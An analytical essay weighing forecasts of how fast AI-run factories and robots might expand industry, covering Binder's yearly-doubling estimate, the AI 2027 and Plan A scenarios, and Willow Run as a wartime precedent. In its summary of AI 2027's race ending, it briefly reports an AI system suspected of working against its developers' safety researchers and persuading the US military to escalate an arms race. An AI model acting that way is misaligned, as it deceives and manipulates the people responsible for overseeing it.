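# How fast could advanced AI expand industry and weapons production? The claims of take-off scenarios and the evidence for them

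## What is being forecast and how speed is measured

An industrial explosion is a hypothetical feedback loop in which automated factories and robots build more factories and robots, so that physical production grows much faster than it ever has with human labour. The forecast assumes AI that can do the cognitive work people do. Proponents argue that such AI could also operate machines, so the number of available workers would no longer limit industrial output. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) calculates that physical output could then double roughly every year. At its current growth rate of about 3 percent a year, the world economy takes a little over twenty years to double.

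Binder, who works at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, took the one-year figure from US government accounts of what each industry buys from the others. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), a research note from the Oxford institute Forethought, reaches a similar figure by rougher methods and suggests that doublings might eventually take only days or weeks. Most economists expect AI to add a few percentage points to growth at best. In a longer series of posts, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder replies that forecasting slow growth amounts to forecasting that AI will not automate all labour. Binder grants that this may be right, but says it is a claim about technology. So people who disagree about the one-year figure may be disagreeing about whether full automation will happen, or about what would follow if it did.

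### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the cognitive work people do, at a competitive cost. Definitions differ slightly in how capable the AI must be. The economists Trammell and Korinek require it to perform at least as well as skilled humans on all cognitive tasks. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, borrow a definition that requires the level of the top tenth of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. Binder's definition adds the condition about cost, which matters a good deal for industrial forecasts because an AI that could run a machine shop for ten times a machinist's wage would not replace machinists.

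Superintelligence is AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. It does not have to come from deeper insight. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, published by 80,000 Hours, describes AI workers of roughly human ability who think sixty times faster, copy themselves instantly and share whatever one copy learns. Take-off is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, together with the changes in the world that follow.

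An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI improves AI, mainly through software. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) traces the idea to I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) offers a more practical test, which is whether advances that would otherwise take years arrive within months or less.

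The industrial loop also needs a test, because robots could become numerous without producing more robots themselves. "Robot" here covers any machine that does physical work under AI control, from a factory arm to a self-driving excavator. Davidson and Hadshar doubt that any single robot will ever copy itself. They picture factories making parts for machines that make parts for other machines, a system that can reproduce itself only as a whole. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel, 2026) sets a threshold for self-amplification, but only for humanoid robots. It divides the rate at which working robots produce new ones by the rate at which robots wear out, then multiplies the result by a term for how productivity changes as the stock grows. Leaving that last term aside, a robot that contributes a fifth of a new robot each year and lasts ten years leaves two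 successors. The population amplifies itself if each robot leaves more than one successor; if each leaves fewer, it depends on factories that people organise. In the paper's baseline scenario, the number of humanoids grows from about ten thousand in 2025 to a billion in 2050 through ordinary human-run manufacturing, without self-amplification.

Neither loop strictly requires the other. Binder assumes no superintelligence and no new technology beyond what is needed to automate labour, and still gets yearly doublings. But in most published accounts, the intelligence explosion comes first, then a burst of research that compresses perhaps a century of technical progress into a decade, and then industrial expansion.

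### Why industry would come second

Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to master physical tasks later than cognitive ones. Physical tasks are more varied, at least compared with those in a field such as AI research. Data about them is also scarce. Office work leaves behind documents, meeting notes and potentially screen recordings, but somebody has to pay to record how a pipefitter works. Finally, cognitive tasks are entirely virtual, so an AI can do them without being slowed by the physical world.

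They also expect the industrial loop to run more slowly once it has begun. They estimate that AI chips double in computation per dollar about every two years and AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less, whereas robot technology takes between one and four years to double. The delays differ even more. A developer that has trained a powerful AI system can run millions of copies at once, but a company that perfected a humanoid robot would need years to build its first million, and a complex factory takes longer to build than an AI system takes to train. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a survey by Denain and Rivière (2026) for the research group Epoch AI, starts from the same contrast between software and manufactured goods. Chan and colleagues also rely on this contrast and confine their analysis to software, because a lab can put an improved AI system back to work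 on research almost immediately, while better hardware usually requires years of manufacturing and construction.

The growth model in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) has a very long gap between the automation of cognitive work and the automation of physical work. Moravec's paradox is the observation that tasks people find easy, such as walking and grasping, are hard for machines. In the model's worked example, labour's share of income settles near one half after AI has automated cognitive work, and reaches zero only by year 100, when physical work has been automated too. But the example assumes that physical work needs far more computing power to automate, so it illustrates what a long gap would look like and is not evidence that there will be one.

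Binder thinks the gap will be short because an AI that could do every remote job would already have mastered real-time control, spatial reasoning and physical prediction, and suitable bodies have existed for decades. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, and operators have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, but those machines lacked a cheap and competent controller. A reader commenting on the forum copy of *The Industrial Explosion* goes further and calls the whole account too slow, because a superintelligence might begin with engineered organisms and use them to build the mines and factories.

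The half of Davidson and Hadshar's case about pace looks stronger than the half about when AI will control robots, because there are records of how long factories take to build. When AI will control robots depends on how far skill at cognitive work carries over to physical work, which nobody has yet observed at the level of AGI.

### What doubles

A doubling time has to specify what is doubling. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR, 2026) reports that the world's factories had 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, 9 percent more than a year before, and that they installed more than 600,000 new ones during the year, an increase of 11 percent. The 5 million robots are a stock, while the 600,000 installations approximate yearly output. At those growth rates, the stock doubles in about eight years and yearly output in under seven. The stock grows by the number of robots installed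 minus the number retired. The 9 percent rise was a net gain of about 410,000 robots, so factories must have retired roughly 200,000.

In a steadily growing economy, the stock of machines and the yearly output take the same time to double. Early in an expansion, their doubling times can differ widely. A new plant that makes 100 machines in its first year and 100 in its second has doubled the stock without raising output. A small base also makes output growth look dramatic. Denain and Rivière estimate that production of humanoid robots doubles every six months, but from a base of only about 16,000 units in 2025, most of which went to research or marketing.

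GDP is a third quantity, and the least suited to this subject. It adds up goods and services at their prices, and an industrial explosion would overturn the prices. Suppose robot output rises a hundredfold while the price of a robot falls to a hundredth. At current prices the industry's sales have not changed, although there are a hundred times as many robots. Statisticians correct for falling prices, but the correction depends on which year's prices they use as weights, and the choice matters more the further prices move. Binder therefore makes no attempt to convert his results into GDP, and argues that military power depends on how much gets built and hardly at all on its dollar value. (The accounts he starts from record dollars too, though in enough detail to follow the tons of steel and kilowatt-hours fairly closely.)

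### The arithmetic of doubling

A quantity that doubles every T years grows by a factor of 2^(t/T) in t years. Over three years, it grows eightfold (2³) if the doubling time is one year and about 2.8-fold (2^1.5) if the doubling time is two years.

Economists often state a continuous growth rate r instead, meaning that at every moment the quantity grows at r times its present size per year. The doubling time is then T = ln 2 / r, where ln 2 is about 0.693. One of Binder's central estimates is a rate of 0.56 per year, which gives a doubling time of 0.693 / 0.56, or about 1.2 years. Because growth compounds within the year, a continuous rate of 0.56 makes the quantity about 75 percent larger after twelve months, rather than 56 percent, and a rate of 0.69 doubles it.

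| Doubling time | Continuous rate per year | Growth over one year | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 years | 0.03 | 1.03 times | about 230 years |
| 2 years | 0.35 | 1.4 times | 20 years |
| 1 year | 0.69 | 2 times | 10 years |
| 6 months | 1.39 | 4 times | 5 years |
| 5 weeks | 7.2 | more than 1,000 times | just under 1 year |

The last column uses the fact that ten doublings multiply a quantity by 1,024. A robot sector that began at a thousandth the size of existing industry and doubled every year would take a decade to match it, and would barely show up in national statistics for most of that time.

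### Start, first speed, acceleration and limit

"How fast will it be?" combines several questions with different answers. One is when the expansion starts, which depends on when AGI arrives, how quickly firms adopt it and what governments allow. Binder thinks that nobody knows whether AGI will come in 2030 or 2050, and that a few years of slow adoption hardly matter compared with that uncertainty. 80,000 Hours describes a "faster" camp, with the scenario AI 2027 as its example, that expects an intelligence explosion lasting three to twelve months, followed by an accelerating industrial explosion. A "slower" camp expects all the feedback loops to speed up together over five to twenty years.

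Growing slowly eventually puts a country further behind than starting late. Take three countries with equal industries. The first begins at once and doubles every year. The second also doubles every year but begins two years later, and from then on it stays at a quarter of the first country's size while both keep doubling. The third begins at once but doubles only every two years. It leads the second until year four, when the second overtakes it. By year ten, the first has grown 1,024-fold, the second 256-fold and the third 32-fold.

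The starting point is a little vague. Davidson and Hadshar expect a stage before the robots in which AI directs human workers. They guess that better-guided workers, better-run firms and office staff moving into manual jobs could together raise physical output about tenfold, which is more than three doublings. This gain would happen only once, because human workers can't build more workers the way robots could build more robots.

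The yearly doubling is a maximum growth rate, the fastest an economy could expand if it put all its output into expansion and already had the right mix of industries. No present economy has that mix, so growth would start more slowly. Binder models the transition in the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* and finds that energy production would take about four years to double the first time and about half as long the second. This is because the industries that make capital goods, such as machinery, are now only a small fraction of US production and have to grow before anything else can. Critics who say one-year doublings are impossible in the first years after AGI therefore don't contradict him.

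Whether growth then accelerates depends on technology. If production methods stay fixed, growth is exponential and the doubling time is constant. If robots get cheaper to make as the world makes more of them, each doubling comes sooner. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the number of robots would double between one and five times before their growth rate itself doubled. As an illustration, suppose the first doubling takes a year and the growth rate doubles in a step after every three doublings, a middle value. The first three doublings then take three years, the next three take eighteen months, and the three after that take nine months. The number of robots grows 512-fold in five and a quarter years, instead of the nine years it would take at a constant rate. Chan and colleagues make a similar calculation for AI software under full automation, with a first doubling of 4.5 months and each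 later one taking 76 percent as long as the one before. Nine doublings then take about 17 months. These are doublings of software quality, not of robots, but the comparison shows how much time a slow first doubling adds.

If the robot example is continued, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into six years, which is impossible. In his paper, Ord separates doubling time from generation time, the time it takes to go once around the feedback loop. He proves that growth can run to infinity by a fixed date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. For industry, the generation time includes the construction lag, the wait between spending resources on a factory and getting output from it. As long as that lag has some minimum, growth can still be faster than exponential, with each generation of factories multiplying capacity by more than the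 last, but capacity cannot become infinite by a fixed date.

Growth of this kind also stops eventually. Ord notes that exponential curves usually turn out to be the early part of an S-curve, which flattens as some limit takes hold. Davidson and Hadshar expect energy to run short before raw materials do, and put the ceiling for humanoid robots at about a billion times the number built so far, or about thirty doublings. A forecast that covers only the first few years after AGI would stay far below that ceiling, so it depends far more on the start date and the first few doubling times.

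Wartime mobilisation and recent arms production can show how fast industry run by people has grown under pressure, and surveys of robot supply chains can show which parts and factories would run short first. Payback calculations and input-output tables estimate how fast industry might grow if AI supplied all the labour, while growth theory can test how much a few slow tasks would reduce that speed. None of these methods yields a probability. The person who cross-posted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), to the Effective Altruism Forum remarked that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but reveal very little about how likely it is.

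## The production timelines in published scenarios

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), one of the best-known forecasts of an industrial explosion, is written as a story. The AI Futures Project, a research group headed by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published it in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, as AI systems take over AI research during 2027. The story has two endings. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain keeps using a system that its safety researchers suspect of working against them. In the "slowdown" ending, it spends a few months rebuilding the system so that people can follow its reasoning. Factories and robots multiply in both endings, and most of the support for how fast this happens is in footnotes and side boxes.

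### The race ending

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's latest system, Agent-5, far exceeds the best human AI researchers by the end of 2027 and can quickly learn to outdo experts in other fields. By the middle of 2028 it is well beyond the top human in every field. An arms race drives the push to build factories. Agent-5 persuades the US military that China is using AI to develop new weapons, and the Chinese systems make the same case to Beijing about the US. Both governments then set up networks of special economic zones, where they waive ordinary rules to speed up building and production.

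Inside the zones, AI acts as central planner. Wall Street invests trillions of dollars, and people who have lost their jobs elsewhere come for very high pay. Agent-5 instructs them through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses, down to the details of factory construction. The expansion therefore starts with human labor, much as Davidson and Hadshar expect. Some of the new capacity makes consumer goods and weapons, but most of it is used to build more capacity. By the end of 2028, the zones produce a million new robots a month.

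A million robots a month is 12 million a year, about twenty times the number of industrial robots that factories installed in 2025. The comparison is loose, though, because the scenario uses "robot" much more broadly. In the slowdown ending, Kokotajlo and colleagues include general-purpose humanoids, autonomous vehicles and specialised assembly-line equipment, and they add in a footnote that many of the machines can't move about and are closer to new kinds of machine tool. US factories already build about a million cars a month, so a million robots would be a much smaller leap if a large share were self-driving vehicles than if most were humanoids, but the scenario gives no breakdown.

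If the zones were self-sufficient, their economy would double in about a year. In the story it doubles faster because the zones also trade with the human economy. The scenario projects that this effect will be huge early on, when the robot economy is small and there is plenty of existing equipment to buy and cannibalise. The effect fades once the robot economy needs more than the human economy can supply. Because part of the early speed comes from moving existing machines and materials into the zones, the rise in robot production in 2028 would not by itself show how fast the robot economy would grow on its own.

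For economic growth in general, the paper gives an acceleration instead of a doubling time. Growth speeds up by about 1.5 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 32, over a few years. The starting point is an economy that doubles every twenty years, so the accelerated economy would double every seven to eight months and triple every year. A doubling time of exactly one year would be an acceleration of 1.3 orders of magnitude, so the figures for the self-sufficient zones and the whole economy are reasonably consistent.

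The AI Futures Project supports these speeds with several reference points. One is the conversion of civilian industry in the Second World War, which it guesses superintelligences could carry out about five times faster. Others are a rough calculation about the weight of car factories and the short doubling times of plants and insects, which lead it to think that a robot economy might eventually double in weeks or less. It also says it basically agrees with a few pages on the subject in a Forethought report, so the two groups' similar figures should not count as independent estimates. Binder's yearly doubling is a better check because he worked it out from government accounts and did not assume superintelligence.

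The end of the scenario is harder to reconcile with the numbers. By late 2029 robots and factories have overcrowded the zones, and new ones open around the world. By early 2030 the robot economy has filled those too, along with large parts of the ocean. If robot production starts at a million a month at the end of 2028 and doubles every seven and a half months, it reaches about 3.6 million a month fourteen months later, with just under 30 million robots built in between. American car plants build that many vehicles in about two and a half years. Even with their factories and solar panels, 30 million robots would not take up much of an ocean. Either the robot economy is growing far faster than the economy around it, which the trade effect might allow for a while, or the scenario overstates how much space the robot economy would fill.

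### Converting car factories

The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* gives more detail about how production might reach a million robots a month. In February 2028 OpenBrain has a system, Safer-3, that is better than top human experts at nearly every cognitive task. The US and China announce their special economic zones that month. Robot design proceeds at superhuman speed, so the delays come from buying and assembling equipment, building the machines and shipping them.

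AI 2027 estimates that, because the US builds about a million cars a month, a company that bought 10 percent of the car factories and converted them might be able to make 100,000 robots a month. OpenBrain, by then worth $10 trillion, begins to do this. It can afford to, because half a percent of its shares would be worth $50 billion, and the factory owners are eager to become partners. Within the story, production of all the new kinds of robot is projected to reach a million a month by the middle of the year.

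The calculation assumes that a converted plant makes one robot for every car it used to make. That rate may be too low for small machines, or far too high if the plant has to wait for motors, gears or sensors that car makers don't use in such numbers. At one robot per car, making a million robots a month would take the capacity of the entire US car industry, or equivalent capacity elsewhere.

The step from 100,000 to a million is also very fast. Even if OpenBrain finished the first conversions within February, output would have to grow tenfold in about four months, doubling roughly every five weeks. That growth would have to come from converting more existing plants, since there would still be few robots available to build new robot factories.

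Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge that no past conversion of assembly lines went this fast. They think the pace is plausible because AI would direct all of the work, showing each worker which piece to install where and tracking every supplier's shipments. They cite a remark by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that Elon Musk built one of the world's largest data centres in about a tenth of the usual time. Their scenario has almost a million superintelligences, each as far above Musk in the relevant skills as Musk is above an ordinary construction manager. They say they heavily discount Huang's remark and would otherwise have projected much faster growth.

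Even a well-managed data centre project is a weak guide to how fast robots could be produced. A data centre is assembled mostly from finished equipment that other firms have already made. A car plant that switches to making robots needs new tooling, and so do its suppliers. Waiting and mistakes take up a large part of most construction schedules, and good management can reduce both, but it can't supply a component that nobody is making in volume.

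The dates in this ending are also inconsistent. Superintelligence arrives only in April 2028, with a system called Safer-4, but OpenBrain starts converting factories about two months earlier, before the superintelligences that are supposed to direct the work exist. The projected million robots a month also comes half a year earlier than in the race ending, although superintelligence comes later. The slowdown was presumably not meant to speed up robot production. The six-month difference between two versions of the same forecast suggests that the production dates are precise only to within about half a year.

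By May the zones are running, and most of the new robots go to factories and construction sites. They match or exceed human dexterity for most kinds of movement, but there are too few of them to take everybody's job, and the Pentagon gets priority. In June, factories around the world are still running around the clock with shifts of newly recruited human workers. In July the US and China agree to a treaty, and the arms build-up slows over the summer. In this ending, the numbers of robots and factories keep growing into the autumn, after the military rivalry that helped start the industrial explosion has ended.

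### Plan A and a ceiling on growth

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published another long scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, this time as a recommendation. In it, the US and China agree to slow AI development and inspect each other's data centres. In the mid-2030s the two governments hold AI at about the level of top human experts for several years while researchers work on making it safe. Superintelligence arrives in 2040, whereas without the agreement it would have come in 2030.

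This slowdown would still be an industrial explosion by ordinary standards. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarizing an 80,000 Hours interview with Kokotajlo, report that GDP in the scenario is growing by about 85 percent a year by 2032–33, which means it doubles every thirteen or fourteen months. Countries cap growth at one doubling a year with tradable permits for computing power. Limiting computing power can slow the whole economy because AI does most of the work. By 2036–37, only 8 percent of Americans still have jobs.

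The figure for the whole decade comes from a footnote that a reader quoted under the AI Futures Project's announcement. The footnote gives an estimate from the authors' economic model that world GDP rises by roughly "200x orders of magnitude" over the 2030s, and would rise further if governments had not agreed to hold back both AI and the building of robots. As the reader suspected, the phrase must be a typing error. It evidently means 200-fold growth, because in the same footnote the average person's real wealth also rises about 200 times while the population barely changes.

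If the world economy grows 200-fold in ten years, it doubles about 7.6 times, or once every 16 months, for average growth of 70 percent a year. Ten years at the cap of one doubling a year would give a 1,024-fold increase, so growth must be below the cap for part of the decade. This fits with growth still building up in the first years.

Prices change so much in the scenario that its dollar figures need careful interpretation. In *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander, who co-authored *AI 2027* and wrote some of the text of Plan A, describes a government dividend for every citizen that rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. That is a 64-fold rise in two years, while an economy growing at the cap could only quadruple. Plan A ties the dividend to computing power because most other goods become extremely cheap. If GDP and the dividend were measured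 the same way, the dividend's share of the economy would have to rise sixteenfold. More likely, the two figures measure different things, and neither can be read as a count of factories or robots.

Governments in *AI 2027* create special economic zones to escape rules and build faster. Plan A also has such zones, but for almost the opposite purpose. They confine AI-assisted growth to areas that all parties can monitor, partly to stop anyone from making biological weapons and partly to keep one country from outgrowing the other. In Alexander's example, the US economy grows by 150 percent a year and China's by 100 percent. The ratio of the US economy to China's then rises by 25 percent a year, and after a decade it is a little over nine times its starting value (1.25^10). A reader of *A History of the Future, 2025-2040*, another long scenario, argued that replicating a little faster usually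 brings only a little advantage. That holds over a year or two, but not over a decade at the growth rates in Alexander's example.

To keep Plan A reversible, Kokotajlo wants the data centres built after the agreement to be destroyed if the agreement collapses. Otherwise, the countries would resume their race with ten or a hundred times more computing power. Some of the capacity added under the plan would therefore last only as long as the agreement.

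The two scenarios differ most in what drives the growth. In *AI 2027*, superintelligence designs the robots and manages the factories. In Plan A, the economy doubles every 16 months on average, even though AI is no better than top human experts and governments hold back robot production. The group's view that growth would be very fast therefore does not depend on superintelligence, although it rests largely on the group's economic model in Plan A and on guesses in *AI 2027*. The 16-month figure describes a scenario rather than a forecast. Rodriguez and Cox report that the group gives Plan A, or something like it, a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening.

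| | *AI 2027*, race ending | *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of rapid expansion | 2028 | February 2028 | Early 2030s |
| Robots, all kinds | A million a month by the end of 2028 (12 million a year) | 100,000 a month from the first converted plants; a projected million a month by mid-2028 | Governments limit production |
| Doubling time | Under a year for the zones' economy; seven to eight months for an economy after the full acceleration | About five weeks for robot output during conversion | About 16 months for world GDP, averaged over the 2030s; capped at one doubling a year |
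| Who directs production | Superintelligence, as central planner | OpenBrain's AI systems, with government backing | Firms and governments using expert-level AI |
| Regulation | Waived inside the zones | Waived inside the zones | Growth confined to monitored zones; permits for computing power |

### Objections about the physical build-out

*Android Dreams*, a scenario about robotics, describes a less direct path to capable robots. It separates narrow tasks with slight variation, such as sorting packages or folding cloth, from general tasks that require the full range of human abilities. Some of its robot companies bet on teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot from a distance. This works for narrow tasks but ultimately fails for general ones, which include construction. Shenzhen fully automates its hundredth factory in the scenario, but automated factories can't multiply on their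 own if people still have to build each new one.

Several readers raised similar doubts about Plan A in the forum discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement. One listed three conditions that would all have to hold. Investors would have to keep funding AI until it earned enough to justify the expense. The supply of computing power would have to avoid years of delay from shortages of power, grid connections, memory chips or chip factories. Robots would have to build and run power plants, mines and factories reliably, without waiting on unpredictable breakthroughs. The reader also noted that the reasoning is partly circular, because robots speed up the construction that supplies more computing power, and that computing power drives the AI progress on which better robots depend.

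The project replied that AI companies' revenues would probably keep growing, because the companies seem close to automating their own research and large parts of office work. It agreed that the physical shortages hold back growth in the scenario, but said they "don't bite hard enough" to prevent the growth rates it describes. It added that anyone who expects full automation of AI research soon should also expect robots that can build power plants and factories soon.

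That last answer depends on how well research skill carries over to physical work, the same uncertainty that divides Binder from Davidson and Hadshar. The answer about shortages comes from a model, so it is only as reliable as the model's figures for how quickly each supply can expand.

Another reader, with long experience in industrial settings, thought that researchers tend to dismiss the practical problems. Seemingly basic work such as folding sheet metal is extremely hard for a machine-learning system, and many simple factory jobs need a specialist. Even on very aggressive assumptions, this reader expected self-building factories to take years to start running, delayed mainly by permits, raw materials and logistics. The reader compared SpaceX with internet companies. SpaceX was founded in 2002, before Facebook, LinkedIn and Reddit, but was only now approaching a stock-market listing,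 nearly a decade after those companies had become household names. The reader suggested that a large industrial robotics company founded today might reach maturity in 2040.

SpaceX is a weak test of the scenarios because it had to work with human engineers and ordinary permits, and the scenarios change both. Special economic zones are meant to remove the delay from permits. Raw materials and logistics are a stronger objection, since people or machines still have to dig a mine even if a government waives the rules for opening it.

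### How the authors' dates have moved

The title of *AI 2027* has caused some confusion about what its authors predicted. In a note added in November 2025, they explained that 2027 was the year they considered most likely for AGI when they published, and that their medians were somewhat later. A forecaster's median is the date by which they think the event has a 50% chance of having happened. It falls after the most likely year when the forecast has a long tail of late dates, as AGI forecasts usually do.

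Rodriguez and Cox give Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of AI research, as of late July 2026, as the end of 2028. In the forum discussion about Plan A, a team member answered a question about timelines with "2029 or 2028 median now, not sure" and promised a proper reassessment. These dates are medians, while the year in the title of AI 2027 was a most likely year, so the gap between them doesn't show that the forecast has slipped by a year or two. If the authors' medians were already somewhat later than 2027 in April 2025, they may have moved very little since.

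In *AI 2027*, AI systems surpass people at every task by the end of 2027, whereas in the more recent Plan A, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if governments had not intervened. The race ending of *AI 2027* allows about a year between superintelligence and production of a million robots a month. With the same gap, superintelligence in 2030 would lead to that level of production in about 2031. The later dates delay production growth by two or three years but don't change its doubling times.

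The authors were also less sure of the pace than their month-by-month story suggests. They thought the progress they placed in 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times slower or faster, so one year of the story could take anywhere from about ten weeks to five years. That range doesn't include any uncertainty about factories.

### Why tell it as a story?

Kokotajlo and colleagues say they wrote a concrete scenario because claims about the future are often too vague to be useful. Working through the whole picture made them notice questions and connections they had missed, and specific predictions let other people judge years later who was right. They compare the exercise to the US military's war games about Taiwan. They admit that guessing the strategy of a system much smarter than they are is like predicting the moves of a far better chess player, but they thought the scenario would lose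 most of its value if it ended by saying only that such a system would find some way to win.

This approach is useful for studying industrial production because it requires an explanation of where the first machines come from, which a bare doubling time of one year does not. In the scenario, the fast start depends on car plants to convert, human workers who will follow instructions from a headset, trade with the ordinary economy, and governments frightened enough to waive their own rules. If any of these were missing, the first year would look quite different. An economist could test each of them separately.

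Events in a single storyline also tend to go more smoothly than they do in reality. Investors keep paying, suppliers deliver, and the converted plants work more or less at once. Suppose that producing a million robots a month by the end of 2028 requires five things to go right, and that each has an 80 percent chance if the ones before it have gone right. The chance of all five is then only about one in three. The chance of ever reaching that output is higher, because other routes could lead to it, perhaps a year or two later. The low odds of a single storyline are therefore a good reason to distrust its dates, but a weaker reason to dismiss the possibility of very fast growth.

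AI 2027 calls its fivefold speed-up over wartime conversion "a reasonable guess" and describes it as very uncertain. Its figure of a million robots a month rests on a proportion of car output and a further tenfold increase that it does not derive. The scenario was informed by about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, including dozens of experts in AI governance and dozens in technical AI work. These experts are well placed to assess an intelligence explosion, but not obviously to estimate how long it takes to retool a factory.

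*AI 2027* describes its forecasts up to 2026 as much better grounded than its later ones, because the earlier forecasts could extend existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. The entire industrial expansion comes after that point. In an earlier scenario, written in 2021, Kokotajlo correctly predicted AI models that reason step by step, sweeping export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million. Alexander credits *AI 2027* with predicting how quickly coding agents would take over in early 2026. These predictions about software, chips and policy are impressive, but none required forecasting how fast a factory could be built.

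## Wartime mobilisation as a precedent

The factory timelines in *AI 2027* rest largely on one historical case, the mobilisation of American industry in the Second World War, when car makers switched to producing aircraft and tanks within a few years. Kokotajlo and his colleagues reason that if ordinary managers could do that, superintelligence could do something similar much sooner.

### From three years to one

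Scott Alexander gives the fullest version of the argument in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, a list of opinions he formed while working on the scenario. His example is Willow Run, the plant near Detroit where Ford built B-24 Liberator bombers. The government asked Ford for a bomber factory, and three years later the factory was producing a bomber every hour. Alexander attributes this speed to almost unlimited money and government support, talented people in charge, and Ford's existing capacity to build and staff factories.

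Alexander then argues that superintelligence would have the same advantages. Investors would supply the money, because hardly anyone would turn down a stake in a superintelligence. Governments would help because they feared their rivals. In his illustration, full automation brings growth of 50 percent a year and half-hearted automation 25 percent, so a country that held back for more than a year or two would fall badly behind. Superintelligences would supply their own talent. OpenAI could buy factories, since in 2025 it was already worth more than all the American car companies except Tesla combined. He expects the first conversions in existing car plants with human workers, perhaps in special zones covering a few blocks of Detroit.

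The last step of the argument is that if officials in the 1940s needed three years, superintelligence could do it in one. Alexander reports this step but writes, "I have to admit I'm skeptical." He adds that his co-authors have done their homework and that he can object only from vague rules of thumb.

In a September 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo said the scenario starts with car plants because he thinks robots need roughly the same types of components and materials as cars. A company with superintelligence would also want to make mining and construction robots, machine tools and ore-processing equipment.

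Rodriguez accepted that the car plants could physically be converted but doubted that anyone would choose to do it. She pointed out that AI companies don't currently do everything they could to get more computing power, because much of it wouldn't be worth the cost. Kokotajlo answered that a race with China would provide a wartime motive and that profit would be another. Investors who had invested $100 billion and seen it pay off, he said, would then invest a trillion.

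That is a reasonable answer about money, but wartime governments did more than pay for things. Denain and Rivière note that a government at war can use its authority to redirect entire industries, whereas a company that buys a car plant gets no control over the thousands of suppliers who have other customers. The special economic zones in the scenario waive rules, but Kokotajlo and colleagues don't describe them as giving anyone such power over the rest of the economy.

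### Five times faster than what?

A footnote in *AI 2027* puts the conversion at "about 5x faster" than the wartime one, assuming that a million superintelligences run it, but does not give the length of the wartime conversion. If the baseline is Alexander's three years, a fivefold speed-up would shorten it to a little over seven months, while going from three years to one is only a threefold speed-up.

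Kokotajlo gave yet another account in the interview. When asked how much lobbying, regulation and slow adoption would delay the transformation, he said "enormously", and that this was why it takes a whole year in the scenario. A job that takes a year at five times wartime speed would have taken five years in wartime, but the United States was at war for less than four.

The figures are more consistent if they cover different periods. In the race ending, OpenBrain releases Agent-5 to the public around the middle of 2028, and the special zones reach a million robots a month by the end of that year. Six months at five times wartime speed equals two and a half years of wartime work, close to Alexander's three. Kokotajlo's "whole year" may mean all of 2028, including the months before conversion begins. On that reading, the fivefold figure applies to the conversion, and Alexander's "one year"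 describes the same events more loosely.

The factor of five is based on the spread of human ability. Kokotajlo observes that the best industrialists build much faster than good ones, who build faster than average ones. If people were close to a natural limit, the best would all be about equally fast. If Elon Musk is twice as fast as other leading industrialists, and a superintelligence is at least twice as fast as Musk, then the superintelligence is at least four times as fast as those other industrialists, and the team guessed five.

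This spread is good evidence that better management still saves time, but weaker evidence about how much of the schedule management controls. In an invented example, a 36-month project spends 24 months on planning, waiting and mistakes, and 12 months on work that takes just as long whoever directs it, such as cutting dies or installing presses. Making the first part five times faster cuts it to about 5 months, but the whole project still takes about 17, a speed-up of only 2.1 times. Even if planning, waiting and mistakes took no time, a project could finish in seven months only if the fixed part took seven months or less.

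Rodriguez also suggested that new regulations and similar obstacles should lengthen the forecast. Kokotajlo replied that the baseline already includes them, because wartime managers faced the same kinds of obstacle and overcame them with time and effort. If superintelligence overcomes obstacles faster, he argued, the speed-up should apply to all of them. He said a specific bottleneck that even a superintelligence couldn't overcome would change his mind. People had proposed several minerals, but none that he looked into came close to being such a bottleneck.

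He is right that critics shouldn't count the same delays twice. But his reply depends on all the delays shrinking in roughly the same proportion. A conversion could also be slow because it involves many ordinary steps that each take a minimum amount of time, even if no single mineral is scarce.

### Willow Run on the record

Ford's Willow Run bomber plant, the most famous example of wartime conversion, was a new factory. Ford broke ground in April 1941 on farmland belonging to Henry Ford, according to Mac's Motor City Garage's *Video Inside the Ford Willow Run Bomber Plant*, and the first bomber flew from the site in September 1942, 17 months later. The plant took another 19 months to reach its celebrated rate. *Willow Run Bomber Plant*, an online collection from The Henry Ford museum, records that workers built 453 aircraft in 468 working hours in April 1944, slightly more than three years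 after the government's request.

This was close to what the planners had expected. William Knudsen, who left the presidency of General Motors to organise war production, allowed 18 months to get tools in place and another 18 to reach peak output, according to Samantha Quigley's article for the Warfare History Network. Half of the three years therefore passed before there was significant output. A superintelligent manager would have to shorten both the tooling period and the rise in production that followed.

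Willow Run's hourly rate applied only to working hours, which were two nine-hour shifts a day, six days a week. An aircraft every hour, day and night, would have come to about 720 a month. The aircraft were also not always ready to fight. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, manufacturers often froze designs to keep production moving and completed many aircraft with flaws, then corrected them in separate modification centres. The armed forces had their own centres for changes based on experience at the front.

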